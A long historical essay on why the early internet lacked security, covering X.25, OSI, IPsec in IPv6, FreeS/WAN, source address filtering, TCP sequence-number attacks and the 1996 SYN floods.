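Outside the military, TCP/IP's main competitors were the Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) family of international protocols, computer manufacturers' private designs, and public networks that used the X.25 standard. None of them lost because it was too secure.

X.25, which the world's telephone administrations agreed on in 1976, defines how a computer connects to a packet network. The network set up a connection before any data flowed and usually charged for its use. Since the operator had to know whom to bill, it normally supplied or checked the caller's address. Customers could also form closed groups that outsiders couldn't call. The operator did not encrypt the data and could read all of it.

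Checked addresses helped network staff trace intruders. In 1986 Clifford Stoll, who managed computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, was following an intruder who came in through Tymnet, a commercial packet network. Tymnet's staff traced the connection to a network in West Germany, although finding the caller took a separate telephone trace. Checked addresses also did not keep users away. France's X.25 network carried the traffic of Minitel, an online service with millions of terminals by the end of the 1980s.

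In 1985 the Defense Science Board described X.25 as the industry's de facto standard but worried about compatibility. Each manufacturer had chosen its own options, so one company's version might not work with another's, and each had built its own higher-level protocols on top. The Board wanted defence agencies to keep insisting on TCP and IP so that any host could reach any other. X.25 could still carry IP packets, and did so on the Defense Data Network. TCP/IP replaced the manufacturers' own protocols on top of X.25 long before it replaced the X.25 networks themselves.

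Ware (1999), in *Arpanet history*, recalls the contest between X.25 and TCP/IP as one of the issues in the AUTODIN II review. He sat on both of the Board's task forces and may have confused them, since the 1985 report discusses X.25 but the 1982 report doesn't.

OSI was the official successor. Its transport protocol did the same job as TCP but could not communicate with it. In 1985 the Board considered it still a laboratory demonstration without broad commercial support, and advised the department to wait for proof of performance and lower cost. Security played no part in that advice. OSI's general model appeared in 1984, but its security architecture followed only in 1989. The architecture specified which layers could provide encryption, authentication and other services, but did not include finished protocols for them. Buyers of OSI products in the late 1980s would not usually have got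 an encrypted network.

The manufacturers' networks varied in security. IBM's Systems Network Architecture, introduced in 1974, offered optional DES encryption between a terminal and a program from the late 1970s. Digital Equipment's DECnet relied mainly on passwords, which it sent unencrypted. IBM's design remained common in large companies throughout the 1980s, so offering encryption evidently didn't drive customers away, though it is harder to say how many of them used it.

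TCP/IP won for other reasons. The Defense Department required it and paid for much of the early software. Berkeley's version of Unix, which universities could get cheaply, included it from 1983. It worked over local networks, leased lines and X.25, and it didn't tie a customer to one manufacturer. By the time OSI products were ready, TCP/IP already had the users. From 1990 the US government required its agencies to buy OSI products, but many went on using TCP/IP, and in 1995 the government stopped requiring OSI exclusively.

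### Heavy and light security

The military cases do support part of the adoption argument. A network that is ready has a great advantage over one waiting for approval. Although the Defense Department could order its users to join AUTODIN II, many kept their private lines while it was late. Universities and companies had no such orders to follow. If every host on the early internet had needed a certified encryption device, growth would have depended on a few factories and on the NSA.

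Costs also fall unevenly on a shared network. The Board noticed that small, unclassified users would pay for features that mattered only to more important users. If encryption had been compulsory on the internet, a physics department might also have felt that it was paying for security that mattered only to others.

But AUTODIN II and Blacker were designed to do something much harder than hide passwords from a wiretapper. Most of the delay came from special hardware and from proving that the system kept data at different classification levels separate. Neither would have been necessary for an optional DES program or an unpredictable starting number in TCP, so AUTODIN II doesn't show that even these simpler measures would have made the internet fail.

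There is less evidence about light security, but it looks favourable. MILNET added a login for dial-in users and kept growing, although its users had little choice about using it. X.25 networks checked callers' addresses and attracted paying customers, and IBM sold networks with optional encryption. None of these was a decentralised network that anyone could join and that encrypted traffic by default, so they are not conclusive evidence of how such a network would have done.

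The one contrary example comes from the ARPANET. Haverty recalls that in the mid-1970s his group at MIT tried to add features the military needed, such as security markings, priorities and approval by superiors, to the email standards. The group mostly failed, because the research community wanted to keep email simple. Researchers could resist even a few extra header fields when those fields served somebody else's needs. They might have been more willing to accept an option that protected their own passwords, but they had good reason to ask for one by 1973, and few did.

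How much a network required of its users therefore matters more than whether the requirement concerned security. A university that had to buy a $25,000 device in 1983 before it could connect might well have chosen DECnet or an X.25 line instead. It would have had no comparable reason to reject a version of TCP with encryption that it could leave switched off.

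## What happened when security was required: IPsec in IPv6

TCP never had encryption that sites could leave switched off, but the internet's engineers later tried a similar approach with IP. In the early 1990s they began to design a replacement for IP because its 32-bit addresses were going to run out. *IPv6 Specification* (Deering and Hinden, 1995) presented the result, IPv6, as the successor to IPv4. The redesign gave the IETF a second chance at the core protocol, at a time when ciphers were public and ordinary computers were fast enough to use them. The IETF required every IPv6 host to include IPsec, which can encrypt and authenticate packets. In 2011 it reduced the requirement to a recommendation, and most internet traffic now gets its encryption from other protocols.

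### From SP3 to IPsec

IPsec descends from an NSA project, though many people blame the NSA for the internet's lack of encryption. From 1986 to 1991, the agency's Secure Data Network System brought manufacturers together to write common security protocols. One of them, SP3, protected packets at the IP level. Others protected TCP-like connections, secured email, or managed keys. Paul Lambert recalls in *Network Encryption* that much of this work was public from about 1988.

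Kent writes in the same collection that the earlier military devices encrypted every packet a host sent. The new project let a host encrypt traffic to some addresses and not others. John Linn, who worked on its commercial side, wrote in 1987 that protected hosts would commonly need to communicate with unprotected ones. Any network that adds encryption gradually needs to allow both encrypted and unencrypted traffic.

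Tony Rutkowski, a former telecommunications official, makes larger claims for the project in *The Untold History of the First Cyber Moonshot*, written with Warner. He says the government put SP3 into its OSI standards in 1989, then abandoned the whole effort when TCP/IP won, and that the TCP/IP engineers borrowed the work without crediting it. Rutkowski spent years on the losing side and still thinks the wrong network won, so his account needs some caution. His complaint about credit is unfair to Atkinson, at least, who told the IPsec mailing list that he had derived IPsec's encryption format directly from SP3. Atkinson (2001) repeated this and added that the main difference was the removal of the sensitivity labels that Blacker used.

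Work on IPsec at the IETF began with a lunch meeting that Phil Karn called in San Diego in 1992. Atkinson's first drafts went online in January 1994, as part of one of the proposals that became IPv6. A February 1995 draft was still titled *IPv6 Security Architecture*. The published standard, *Security Architecture for the Internet Protocol* (Atkinson, 1995), came out that August and covered IPv4 as well. Nobody had to move to IPv6 to get IPsec, so any comparison between IPv4 and IPv6 is weaker.

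### What happens to a packet

The Authentication Header, one of IPsec's two formats, adds a check value to each packet. The sender computes this value from a secret key and the whole packet, except for fields that routers have to change. The receiver can then detect a false source address or altered contents, but anyone on the path can still read the packet. Atkinson expected the header to avoid export controls because it doesn't keep the contents secret.

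The Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP) encrypts packet data and can also authenticate it. In transport mode, it protects what the packet carries, such as a TCP segment, and leaves the original IP header readable. In tunnel mode, it encrypts the entire original packet, including its header, and puts a new header in front. Tunnel mode suits a gateway that protects a whole office. An eavesdropper between two such gateways sees only their addresses, not which computers behind them are communicating.

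Before either format can work, the two ends need a security association, which is a record of the algorithms, keys and expiry time for traffic in one direction. The receiver normally chooses a number to identify it. A packet from host A to host B in transport mode then goes through these steps:

1. A looks up the association for traffic to B, encrypts the contents and adds B's number.
2. Routers forward the packet as usual, using the readable IP header.
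3. B uses the number and the destination address to find the right key.
4. B checks and decrypts the contents and hands them to TCP.

Replies need a second association, and the keys in both should change regularly.

Administrators can enter keys by hand, but for more than a few machines the work has to be automatic. The 1995 standard did not include a protocol for this. The IETF published one, the Internet Key Exchange (IKE), only in 1998, and a simpler version in 2005. The later version normally takes four messages:

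1. A proposes ciphers and sends a random number and its half of a Diffie–Hellman exchange.
2. B chooses a cipher and sends its own random number and half. Both sides can now derive keys, and they encrypt everything that follows.
3. A states its identity and proves it, either by signing its earlier message or by using a secret it already shares with B.
4. B does the same, and the two hosts have their first pair of associations.

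The proofs expose an intermediary only if A already has B's public key, a shared secret, or a certificate from somebody A trusts. IKE can negotiate everything else, but A's reason to trust B has to come from outside the protocol.

### The requirement and its withdrawal

IETF standards give fixed meanings to a few capitalized words. Atkinson defined MUST as an absolute requirement and SHOULD as a requirement that implementers can set aside for good reasons after weighing the consequences. Atkinson wrote that all IPv6 hosts MUST implement the Authentication Header. Deering and Hinden listed both that header and ESP as parts of a full IPv6 implementation.

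None of this required anyone to turn IPsec on. Atkinson's main objective was to make strong protection available to "users who desire security" without adversely affecting everyone else.

*IPv6 Node Requirements* (Loughney, 2006) gathered the rules for IPv6 hosts into one document and kept IPsec, including both formats, as a MUST. DES, previously the required cipher, became one that hosts SHOULD NOT support, and triple DES and the newer AES replaced it. Hosts also had to support NULL encryption, which leaves the data readable, for connections that needed only authentication. Two hosts could therefore use ESP in full compliance with the standard without encrypting their data.

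The weak point of the requirement was key management. Under Loughney's text, hosts MUST accept manually entered keys but only SHOULD support automatic key management. This contradicted the IPsec architecture it made compulsory, which requires both. A manufacturer who followed the looser wording could sell a host that could encrypt but had no practical way to agree on a key with an unfamiliar host. In a 2008 comment on a related draft, Thomas (*v6ops-nat64-pb-statement-req*) called IPsec without key management "pretty useless in practice".

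The requirement also had no enforcer. The IETF does not inspect products, and Loughney's document was only informational, so one participant in the debate argued that it meant basically nothing. Someone signing as Thomas replied that people followed it anyway, and that the Defense Department and the government's standards institute had relied on it heavily in writing purchasing rules. Those rules gave companies that sold to the US government some reason to include IPsec, but many other IPv6 devices came without it.

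In February 2008 the IETF's IPv6 mailing list discussed a proposal to drop the IPsec mandate. The best defence of the mandate came from an engineer who signed himself Tony. He wrote that IPv6 devices would be used in places where nobody could know in advance what they would have to talk to, so any two products needed at least one secure method in common. He thought the alternative was "47 flavors of security" that people never configured correctly or fully understood. Operators of closed networks, he added, could tell their suppliers to leave IPsec out. He predicted that if the IETF changed the requirement to SHOULD, manufacturers would never implement it.

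His side lost when *IPv6 Node Requirements* (Jankiewicz, 2011) reduced the whole IPsec architecture to SHOULD. The document explains that no single technology had proved ideal for every purpose, and that IPsec was unlikely to displace rivals such as SSH and TLS, which protects websites. Some devices ran only one or two applications that could have their own protection, and some sensors were too small for the full architecture. It also warns that procedures, key distribution and certificates all affect security in practice, and that a weakness in any of them can undermine the rest. Entering keys by hand, the only method Loughney had firmly required, was now "not recommended".

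*IPv6 Node Requirements* (Chown, 2019) kept the recommendation and nearly all the reasons. The IETF's July 2026 draft of the next version does the same.

Tony's prediction was too pessimistic. Windows, Linux and Apple's systems all include IPsec. In a 2015 mailing list post, Beckman thought that the vast majority of IPv6 hosts had it, although he gave no measurements. Probably neither the original MUST nor the later change to SHOULD had much effect on how many systems included IPsec.

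### How much traffic uses it

When Jankiewicz's document appeared in December 2011, well under 1% of Google's users connected over IPv6. By the mid-2020s, close to half did. The IETF withdrew the IPsec requirement before the public had started to use IPv6. The requirement was therefore never tested under normal conditions, because hardly anyone used the protocol for most of the 16 years that IPsec was compulsory.

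A reliable figure for the share of IPv6 traffic that carries IPsec is hard to find. Google's figures cover only the addresses, not IPsec use. An observer on a major line could count ESP packets, because the header before the encrypted part always contains the number 50, but would miss those that travel inside another protocol to get through home routers. The share is probably small, because web browsers, mail programs and most apps use TLS, and operating systems don't normally try to set up IPsec with a website. In a 2010 message, Raj, another participant in the IETF debate, wrote that hosts used IPsec mainly to connect to private networks.

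### Private networks

IPsec succeeded in that role. A company with offices in several cities can put a gateway in each one and send traffic between them through encrypted tunnels over the public internet, which is usually much cheaper than leasing private lines. Atkinson foresaw this use in 1995, when he wrote that encryption between gateways was most valuable for building private virtual networks across an untrusted backbone. Employees can also use IPsec to connect their laptops to the office network.

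Such a network avoids the problem of trust between strangers because one organisation owns both ends and can issue the keys itself. Linking every pair of twenty offices takes only 190 tunnels, or 19 if all traffic passes through a head office. The computers behind the gateways need no new software. In effect, companies were buying a cheaper and more convenient form of the Private Line Interface, and like its military users, they formed closed groups.

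IPsec can also reach the general public when somebody has already distributed the keys. Many mobile phones can make calls over Wi-Fi, normally by using IKE and IPsec to build a tunnel to the phone company. The SIM card contains a secret that the company shares with that customer, so the owner doesn't have to configure anything. This is good evidence that IPsec was not too complicated or too slow for ordinary users.

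### FreeS/WAN

The most determined attempt to protect traffic between strangers with IPsec came from outside the IETF. John Gilmore, a co-founder of the digital-rights group EFF, started the FreeS/WAN project in 1996 to write a free version of IPsec for Linux. He hoped to protect 5% of internet traffic against passive wiretapping by the end of that year and a growing share after that. Because of the export rules, the project accepted no code from Americans. It also refused to include single DES, which the standard required. Gilmore had led the building of EFF's DES Cracker, so he knew how weak the cipher was.

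FreeS/WAN called its method opportunistic encryption. When a computer was about to send a packet to a new address, the software looked in the domain name system for a public key listed under that address. If it found one, it used IKE to set up an encrypted tunnel, and each side checked the other's signature against the published key. If it found none, it normally sent the packet unencrypted. Two administrators could therefore protect the traffic between their networks without contacting each other first. From version 2.0, released in 2003, the software tried this by default.

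But even with encryption on by default in the software, a computer's owner still had to publish its key before connections could be encrypted. For incoming connections, the key had to go in the part of the name system that lists information by numerical address. Internet providers usually controlled those entries, and most customers could not change them. The name system's answers were also unsigned in most places, so an active attacker could forge a key or hide that one existed. Gilmore accepted this risk for the time being because the first aim was to stop passive listeners.

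FreeS/WAN ended in 2004, far short of its goal for encrypted traffic. Its software continued in successor projects, largely because people used it to build private networks. With FreeS/WAN, two sites no longer had to make an agreement in advance, but each still had to do some work that brought no benefit until many others had done it too.

### Why it did not spread further

The lack of common keys best explains why IPsec succeeded in some places and failed in others. It worked where a company or a phone operator could issue keys, but stalled where strangers had to find each other's keys. The IETF could have avoided this problem by accepting encryption without authentication, and in 2008 it published a way to use IPsec like that. By then IPsec was 13 years old, and few people noticed.

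Niels Ferguson and Bruce Schneier, two cryptographers who reviewed IPsec in 1999, thought it better than any earlier protocol for protecting IP, but too complicated for anyone to evaluate properly. They blamed design by committee. IPsec's two formats and two modes gave four basic ways to do much the same job. They proposed dropping the Authentication Header and transport mode, and making ESP always authenticate what it encrypted. Later events partly supported them. By the end of 2005 the IETF had made the Authentication Header optional in IPsec itself, yet Loughney's document still required it a few months later, so even the people writing the standards had trouble keeping them consistent. Complexity must have put off many administrators, but it did not stop companies from building private networks with the same protocols, and TLS also had plenty of flaws and options.

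Address translation interfered with IPsec on IPv4. Home and office routers let many computers share one public address by rewriting the addresses in each packet. A receiver checking the Authentication Header detects this change as tampering and rejects the packet. ESP hides the port numbers that the router uses to tell computers apart. Engineers solved this by wrapping ESP packets in another protocol, UDP, but the standard appeared only in 2005. IPv6 has enough addresses that computers don't need to share them, so translation can't directly explain why IPsec remained rare there. It may have contributed indirectly, because programmers wanted one method that worked for all their users, and for many years nearly all of those users were on IPv4.

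Export controls are a weaker explanation. They hindered the first products and kept Americans from contributing to FreeS/WAN, but the government relaxed them in January 2000. IPv6 had almost no users then, and the mandate stayed in force for more than a decade afterward.

TLS was easier to adopt than IPsec because a browser company and a website could use it without waiting for a new operating system or asking a network administrator. It also checked the right identity. A customer wants to know that a site belongs to a particular bank, and a TLS certificate contains the site's name, whereas IPsec usually establishes an association with an address or a machine. Programs had no standard way to ask the operating system for IPsec or to find out whom it had authenticated, so a banking program could not safely rely on it even if it was running. Bradner had hoped in 1995 that packet encryption would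 protect programs written without security in mind. It could have done so, but the programs whose developers cared most about security needed more information than it gave them. This is very close to what Saltzer and colleagues had predicted.

Once TLS protected the most sensitive traffic, there was less to gain from solving IPsec's key problem. I think these two explanations together are enough and the others mostly affected the speed.

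### Requiring the code and requiring its use

IPv6 required manufacturers to include, at their own expense, a security feature that most customers could not use without keys. Hosts without it still worked with every other host, so customers had no reason to complain. Under those conditions, a required security feature goes unused or is never built. This is strong evidence that a line in the 1981 specification would not have been enough to secure the network, as critics of the internet's designers sometimes assume it would have been.

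A requirement to use encryption would have worked differently, because hosts would have had to reject unprotected packets. A manufacturer that ignored the rule would have sold machines that couldn't communicate. The switch from NCP to TCP/IP worked this way, since sites that had not converted by January 1983 lost their connection. The IETF never tried such a requirement with IPv6, and it might well have failed, since every host would have needed keys from the first day and anyone who found this too troublesome could have stayed on IPv4.

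QUIC, a later protocol, shows that compulsory encryption is at least possible. Google began developing it in 2012, and the IETF standardised it in 2021. It does much of TCP's work for the web and has no unencrypted mode. It spread quickly, but its designers had advantages that the designers of IPv6 lacked. Websites already had certificates, QUIC made pages load faster, and a few large companies controlled both the popular browsers and many of the busiest servers.

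In 1983 the Defense Department had even more control over its hosts than those companies had over the web, and it could have issued the keys for a few hundred of them. IPv6 is therefore weak evidence about whether compulsory encryption would have worked on the ARPANET. It is much better evidence about the optional standard that the technology of 1981 could have supported. Most sites would probably not have used that standard unless the department had also run a key centre and told them to switch it on.

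## The cheap protections that were available

Some protections work without keys or anyone else's cooperation, unlike IPsec, which does nothing for a host until the other end also has keys. A network operator can discard packets with false source addresses, and a programmer can make TCP's starting sequence numbers hard to guess. The omission of such protections is the hardest to excuse, because slow machines, secrecy and key distribution don't explain it.

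### Addresses that the network supplied

The ARPANET originally identified the host that sent each message, rather than relying on the host to supply its own address. In the 1978 specification by Bolt Beranek and Newman, a host put a 96-bit block of control information in front of each message, with a field for the destination but none for the sender. On delivery, the network replaced the destination with the source. The sending switch could identify the host by the cable the message had arrived on, without any cryptography. This prevented a host from faking which machine had sent a message, although it could still give a false user.

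The switches could also refuse traffic. *Some Changes to the IMP and the IMP/Host Interface* (1974), a notice to the ARPANET's sites, announced that on ARPA's instructions the switches would soon check whether two hosts had administrative permission to communicate. The check would normally run only when the two had not communicated for two minutes, so it would take almost no processor time. The initial setting allowed every host to communicate with every other.

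By 1983 some hosts needed several names, so a switch could no longer fill in the source automatically. Malis (1983) proposed in *The ARPANET 1822L Host Access Protocol* that the host fill it in and the switch check it. The switch would look up the name in a table from the network's operations centre and, if the name did not belong to that host, return an error instead of delivering the message. Older switches lacked the memory for these tables, but the ARPANET had already replaced them all. The document is a specification published for comment, so it doesn't prove that anyone used the check, but it shows that engineers understood source address validation and thought it practical in the year the ARPANET moved to TCP/IP.

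TCP/IP lost this protection almost by accident, because the IP header travelled inside the message, where the switches did not read it. From 1983 a packet crossing the ARPANET therefore had two source addresses, one guaranteed by the network and one written by the sending host. An ARPANET host's internet address included its host number and switch number, so the receiver could have compared the two source addresses and rejected any packet where they didn't match. The check would have taken a few lines of code, but it would have worked only for packets that had crossed no other network.

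### Marks on packets in the Defense Data Network

In 1983 the Defense Communications Agency was introducing a coarser check on the military network, alongside the encryption. Its design assigned each host to one or more of 16 "routing communities". The switch where a packet entered the network marked it with the sender's communities. The switch at the other end compared the mark with its own table and delivered the packet only if the receiver belonged to one of those communities.

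A supply depot in communities 3 and 7, for example, could send packets to a host in 7 and 12, but not to a host in 12 alone. With one bit for each community, the mark on each packet would take 16 bits, and comparing it with the host's communities would take a single machine instruction.

The mark identified a group, so it couldn't stop one member from posing as another. It also depended on whoever kept the tables, which a monitoring centre controlled. But the sender's host had no part in making the mark and so could not forge it. The receiving side could therefore rely on it, unlike the "security" label in the IP header, which the sending host wrote.

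### Why joining networks made the check harder

Both methods worked because one organisation ran every switch. When a packet entered the ARPANET through a gateway, the switch could verify only which gateway had sent it. The 1978 specification had reserved space for a source network, but that field was always zero. Many machines behind the gateways were on local networks such as Ethernet, where they all shared a cable and no switch could identify which one had sent a packet.

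Checking source addresses was even harder for a gateway in the middle of the internet, because a packet from Stanford might legitimately arrive on any of several lines, depending on which routes were working. An obvious test is whether a reply to the source address would leave on the line the packet came in on. Ferguson and Senie considered recommending this test in *Network Ingress Filtering* (2000), the IETF's main advice on the subject, but decided against it because internet traffic often takes different paths in each direction.

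None of this affects the router at a site's own exit. That router needs only a list of the addresses inside the site, which the site's administrators had to know anyway. Ferguson and Senie give the example of a customer whose addresses all begin with 204.69.207. The router forwards a packet from the customer if the first 24 bits of its source address match those three numbers, and otherwise discards it.

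| Source address | Who sent the packet | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 204.69.207.18 | The host that owns the address | Forwarded |
| 192.168.0.4 | An attacker using an address that cannot be reached | Discarded |
| 12.0.0.7 | An attacker posing as a host on another network | Discarded |
| 204.69.207.99 | An attacker posing as a neighbour | Forwarded |

The main gap, shown in the last row, is that the attacker can still choose among 256 addresses. That is far fewer than 4.3 billion, and the victim at least learns which network to complain to. The filter also doesn't stop eavesdropping or floods from real addresses.

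In 1983 a network number took up the first 8, 16 or 24 bits of an address, so the test would have been the same. A slow minicomputer might have needed ten instructions of 10 microseconds each, or 0.1 milliseconds per packet. A packet carrying a single keystroke took 6.6 milliseconds to send over a 50 kbit/s line. The test would have added about 1.5% to that time, and much less for a long packet.

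The filter caused trouble for a few users. A customer with two providers might send packets through one with addresses that belonged to the other, so both providers needed the full list of the customer's addresses. Mobile IP, a 1996 scheme that let a travelling computer keep its home address, broke because the computer's packets looked forged to the network it was visiting. The scheme's designers fixed this by sending outgoing packets through the home network. Dial-in customers were the easiest to check, since each normally had a single valid address, assigned by the provider.

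### Starting numbers that an attacker could guess

Morris described his attack on TCP's starting sequence numbers in February 1985. The TCP standard called for a number that rose by one every four microseconds, so that a stray packet from an old connection would not accidentally be taken as part of a new one. Berkeley Unix raised the number by only 128 a second and 64 for each connection, which left an attacker very little to guess. Its next release raised the number about a thousand times as fast, but still in fixed steps.

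Following the standard exactly would not have been enough either. The standard advanced the server's starting sequence number 250,000 times a second, so an attacker who could predict a packet's arrival to within 10 milliseconds would have only about 2,500 numbers to guess from. At five seconds per attempt, the attacker would have an even chance of success in under two and a half hours. Bellovin made a similar calculation in 1989. With 32 unpredictable bits, reaching an even chance the same way would take about 470 years, though an attacker with a fast line could send many guesses at once.

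On 25 December 1994 an intruder used the method against Tsutomu Shimomura, a security researcher in San Diego, who later identified the intruder as Kevin Mitnick. The intruder stopped a server from replying by filling its queue of unfinished connections. He then opened a series of connections to a workstation that trusted the server, and saw the workstation's starting number rise by exactly 128,000 each time. He forged a connection that appeared to come from the server and sent one command, which told the workstation to trust every host on the internet. By Shimomura's account, this last stage took less than 16 seconds.

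Bellovin published a proper fix through the IETF in May 1996, more than 11 years after Morris's paper. The computer keeps the standard's clock but adds an offset. It calculates the offset by scrambling the two addresses, the two port numbers (which identify the programs) and a secret. Each pair of hosts gets its own series, so an attacker who opens an ordinary connection learns nothing about the number the trusted host would receive.

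Strictly speaking, the scrambling function is cryptography, but the secret never leaves the machine, so nobody has to distribute a key, and other hosts need no changes. A programmer in 1985 could have used DES for this, as Bellovin proposed four years later. Adding a random amount to the number each time would have taken less computation but been weaker, because ordinary random-number routines are predictable to anyone who sees enough of their output.

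These fixes would have stopped Morris's remote attack but little else. They don't help against an attacker who can watch the packets, because that attacker can read the sequence number instead of guessing it.

### Addresses used as passwords

Morris's attack was dangerous mainly because Berkeley's remote-login tools accepted a host's address as proof of its identity. An administrator listed trusted hosts in a file, and users on those hosts could log in without a password. Anyone used to the older ARPANET protocol had some reason to trust addresses, because the switches had confirmed the source of every message.

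Even the Defense Data Network relied on addresses to some extent. A switch would act on a control message if its header showed the address of a monitoring centre and its sequence number was higher than the last message's. Morris's method forged roughly these two things. The military version was safer if the network itself checked sources, as Malis proposed, but this isn't explicit in the plan.

Abolishing trusted hosts would have been simple to program, but users would have had to type a password for every connection. The password would have crossed the network unencrypted, and any machine on a shared Ethernet could have recorded it. Address-based trust protected passwords from eavesdroppers but let in people who could forge addresses, which was a defensible tradeoff inside a single building in 1983.

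Trusting a computer because of its source address was indefensible across the internet, but a site could limit the danger without help from others. Its router could discard packets that arrived from outside with a source address from inside, and the site that did this work would also have received the benefit. Shimomura's server and workstation were at the same site, so this rule would have stopped the 1994 attack. Bellovin had already suggested it in a 1989 paper, where he noted that it would fail for an organisation whose two trusted networks communicated across a backbone that others shared.

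The same paper described an easier attack that required no guessing. IP let a sender specify a packet's route, and many hosts sent their replies along that route in reverse. An attacker could therefore forge a trusted address and still receive the replies. Few ordinary users needed the feature, so manufacturers could have shipped hosts and routers with it turned off.

### Settings that came switched on

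Some manufacturers made address-based trust much less secure than Berkeley had. For years Sun, a leading maker of workstations, shipped its machines with a trust file containing a single plus sign, which made them trust every host on the network. Administrators who knew about this could fix it by deleting the plus sign, but Sun could have fixed it for every new customer by deleting it before shipping.

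Other defaults made machines easier to jam. Many hosts ran two small test services, one that returned whatever it received and one that answered any packet with a string of characters. An attacker could send the first service a packet that appeared to come from the second, and the two would then reply to each other indefinitely. Ferguson and Senie advised administrators to block all outside packets to such services. Since hardly anyone used the services, the safest default was to leave them off.

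Routers had a more dangerous default, which was to pass any packet addressed to a whole network to every machine on it. An attacker could send echo requests to a network of 100 machines, with the victim's address forged as the sender, and all 100 would reply to the victim. A 56 kbit/s modem could therefore generate 5.6 Mbit/s of traffic, enough to fill more than three of the 1.5 Mbit/s lines that many companies rented. By the late 1990s this was a common way to attack a site.

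The IETF's 1995 requirements for routers made the internet less safe by making forwarding these packets the default, and the IETF reversed the rule only in 1999. Manufacturers could easily have shipped routers with the feature switched off. Doing so required no extra equipment and inconvenienced very few people, and it would have worked even if nobody filtered forged addresses.

### The floods of 1996

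In September 1996, somebody used forged connection requests to knock Panix, a New York internet provider, off the network. The three messages that open a TCP connection made this easy. When the first message arrived, the server reserved an entry in a table, replied with the second, and waited for the third. If the source address was false and unreachable, the third message never came, and the entry stayed until it expired.

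Many systems derived from Berkeley Unix had a table that held only about eight unfinished connections for each service, and kept each one for 75 seconds. An attacker could therefore block a service with eight packets every 75 seconds, or about one every nine seconds, which was easy even with an old modem. If the attacker changed the false address each time, blocking any one address was useless. If the false address belonged to a real organisation, blocking it would also cut off innocent people.

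Experts had known about the weakness for years. Ferguson and Senie cite a Wall Street Journal report that Bill Cheswick removed a chapter about it from his and Bellovin's 1994 book on firewalls, because administrators had no effective defence and he didn't want to encourage attacks. Leaving the chapter out was reasonable for an author, but it did nothing to make manufacturers enlarge their tables.

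A connection-request flood exhausts a table inside the host, so the host's software can defend against it, unlike a flood that fills the victim's line. Manufacturers quickly changed their software to handle far more unfinished connections. Within weeks of the Panix attack, Daniel Bernstein and others worked out a method that needs no table entry. The server calculates its starting number from the addresses and a secret, keeps no record of the request, and checks the number when the third message returns it. Unpredictable starting numbers, which would have blocked Morris's attack, could therefore also have reduced the harm from these floods if anyone had thought of using them this way.

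Fixing the network took longer. In *Network Ingress Filtering*, published 16 months after the Panix attack, Ferguson and Senie (1998) asked providers to filter source addresses. This first version of their advice was purely informational and bound nobody. Ferguson (2000), in *Fwd*, a message to North American network operators, reported that the IETF had approved the advice as a "Best Current Practice" on 15 February. Floods had taken Yahoo, eBay and other large sites offline the week before. The final version appeared in May, more than 15 years after Morris's paper.

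Many providers ignored the advice to block packets with forged source addresses. The Spoofer project asks volunteers to run a program that sends such packets and records which ones get out. In the year to August 2019, at least a quarter of the networks it tested let them through. The volunteers are not a random sample, so the true share could be higher or lower.

### Who would have paid for filtering

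The usual explanation for not filtering is that it protects other providers' customers. The provider has to keep the list of addresses up to date, and a mistake cuts off a paying customer. On some 1990s routers, filters also slowed all other traffic. If the provider doesn't filter, the victim of a resulting attack is probably on another network and may never discover where the packets came from.

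The advice itself tends to confirm this, since Ferguson and Senie appeal mainly to the good of the internet community and the responsibility of administrators. They also mention some benefits to those who filter. A provider can trace an attack within its own network more easily, and a company can catch a machine plugged into the wrong network or stop a disgruntled employee from attacking others anonymously. These benefits are real, but few managers would have given them priority.

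But incentives can't be the whole explanation. The Spoofer project also tested the opposite filter, which blocks packets from outside that claim to come from inside. That filter mainly protects the network that installs it, yet at least two-thirds of the networks tested lacked it. Perhaps their owners thought the danger had passed, since by 2019 few programs relied on addresses to verify a sender. Still, the result suggests that ignorance and inertia also mattered, and a rule or a better default can overcome those without changing who benefits.

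The 1983 switchover was one opportunity to make such a rule. The Defense Communications Agency had run the ARPANET since 1975. According to Bolt Beranek and Newman, the control centre could send a complete new version of the software to every switch in an hour or two. But the switches didn't read IP headers, so the simplest rule would have applied to gateways. Any site attaching a gateway would have had to discard outgoing packets with source addresses from outside the site. Staff could have tested a site by asking someone there to send a forged packet, and disconnected the site if the packet got through.

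The agency had the knowledge, equipment and authority to enforce a rule against false addresses, but it lacked a reason to. Morris had not yet published his attack, nobody had flooded the network with forged packets, and Postel was struggling to get hosts converted at all. The rule would have required little effort, but few people took the danger seriously. Its absence in 1983 is understandable, though the older ARPANET protocol had automatically provided something better.

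The excuse is much weaker for NSFNET, because the National Science Foundation already attached conditions to its money. The foundation's technical advisers published requirements for gateways in 1986, a year after Morris's paper, and those requirements were an obvious place for a filtering rule. From 1988 the operators kept a database of which network numbers each regional network could announce, and used it to reject false routes. They could have used the same database to catch most false source addresses.

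A filter on the backbone would have had to search hundreds of entries for every packet, on top of finding the route, while a filter at each campus exit would have needed only one or two comparisons. The foundation could have made the campus filter a condition of funding and used the backbone for occasional checks. Unlike the IPsec requirement in IPv6, this rule would have governed what a site did, not just what software it had, and an inspector could have checked compliance with one packet.

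That condition would have lapsed with the funding in 1995, but by then manufacturers would have spent years selling routers to campuses that needed the filter, and they might well have shipped them with it on. In fact, in the router requirements it published that year, the IETF recommended that routers be able to check source addresses but required the check to be off by default. That was sensible for a router in the middle of the internet, because routes often differed in each direction. But it was the wrong setting for a router that connected a single office or campus, and most of the world's networks were of that kind.

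Even a widely used filter would have had gaps, since an attacker needs only one network without it. A student on a campus that used the filter could not have forged an outside address. A more determined attacker could have broken into a machine elsewhere and worked from there, but that would have taken more effort and carried a greater chance of being traced.

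## How much later harm a secured network would have prevented

Encryption and address checks were worth adding early only if they would have stopped later attacks. The table lists seven well-documented attacks and the network protection, if any, that would have stopped each one. The entries rest on the generous assumption that every network had three protections switched on: encryption between hosts, a check on source addresses, and a check that networks announce routes only for addresses they are entitled to announce.

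| Attack | How it worked | Network protection that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | A program copied itself between Unix machines through software flaws, guessed passwords and lists of trusted hosts | None |
| Password thefts, 1993–94 | Intruders who controlled one machine recorded logins from other machines on the same local network | Encryption between hosts, for most of the passwords |
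| Phishing of John Podesta, 2016 | A fake security warning from Google led the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign to a fake login page | None |
| Flood against Dyn, 2016 | Home cameras and video recorders, hijacked through factory-set passwords, overwhelmed a company that looked up internet names for major websites | None |
| Flood against GitHub, 2018 | Attackers sent small requests in GitHub's name to badly configured servers, which sent enormous replies to GitHub | Source address checks |
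| Theft from users of MyEtherWallet, 2018 | False routes diverted requests for the site's address, and false answers sent users to a copy of the site | Route checks |
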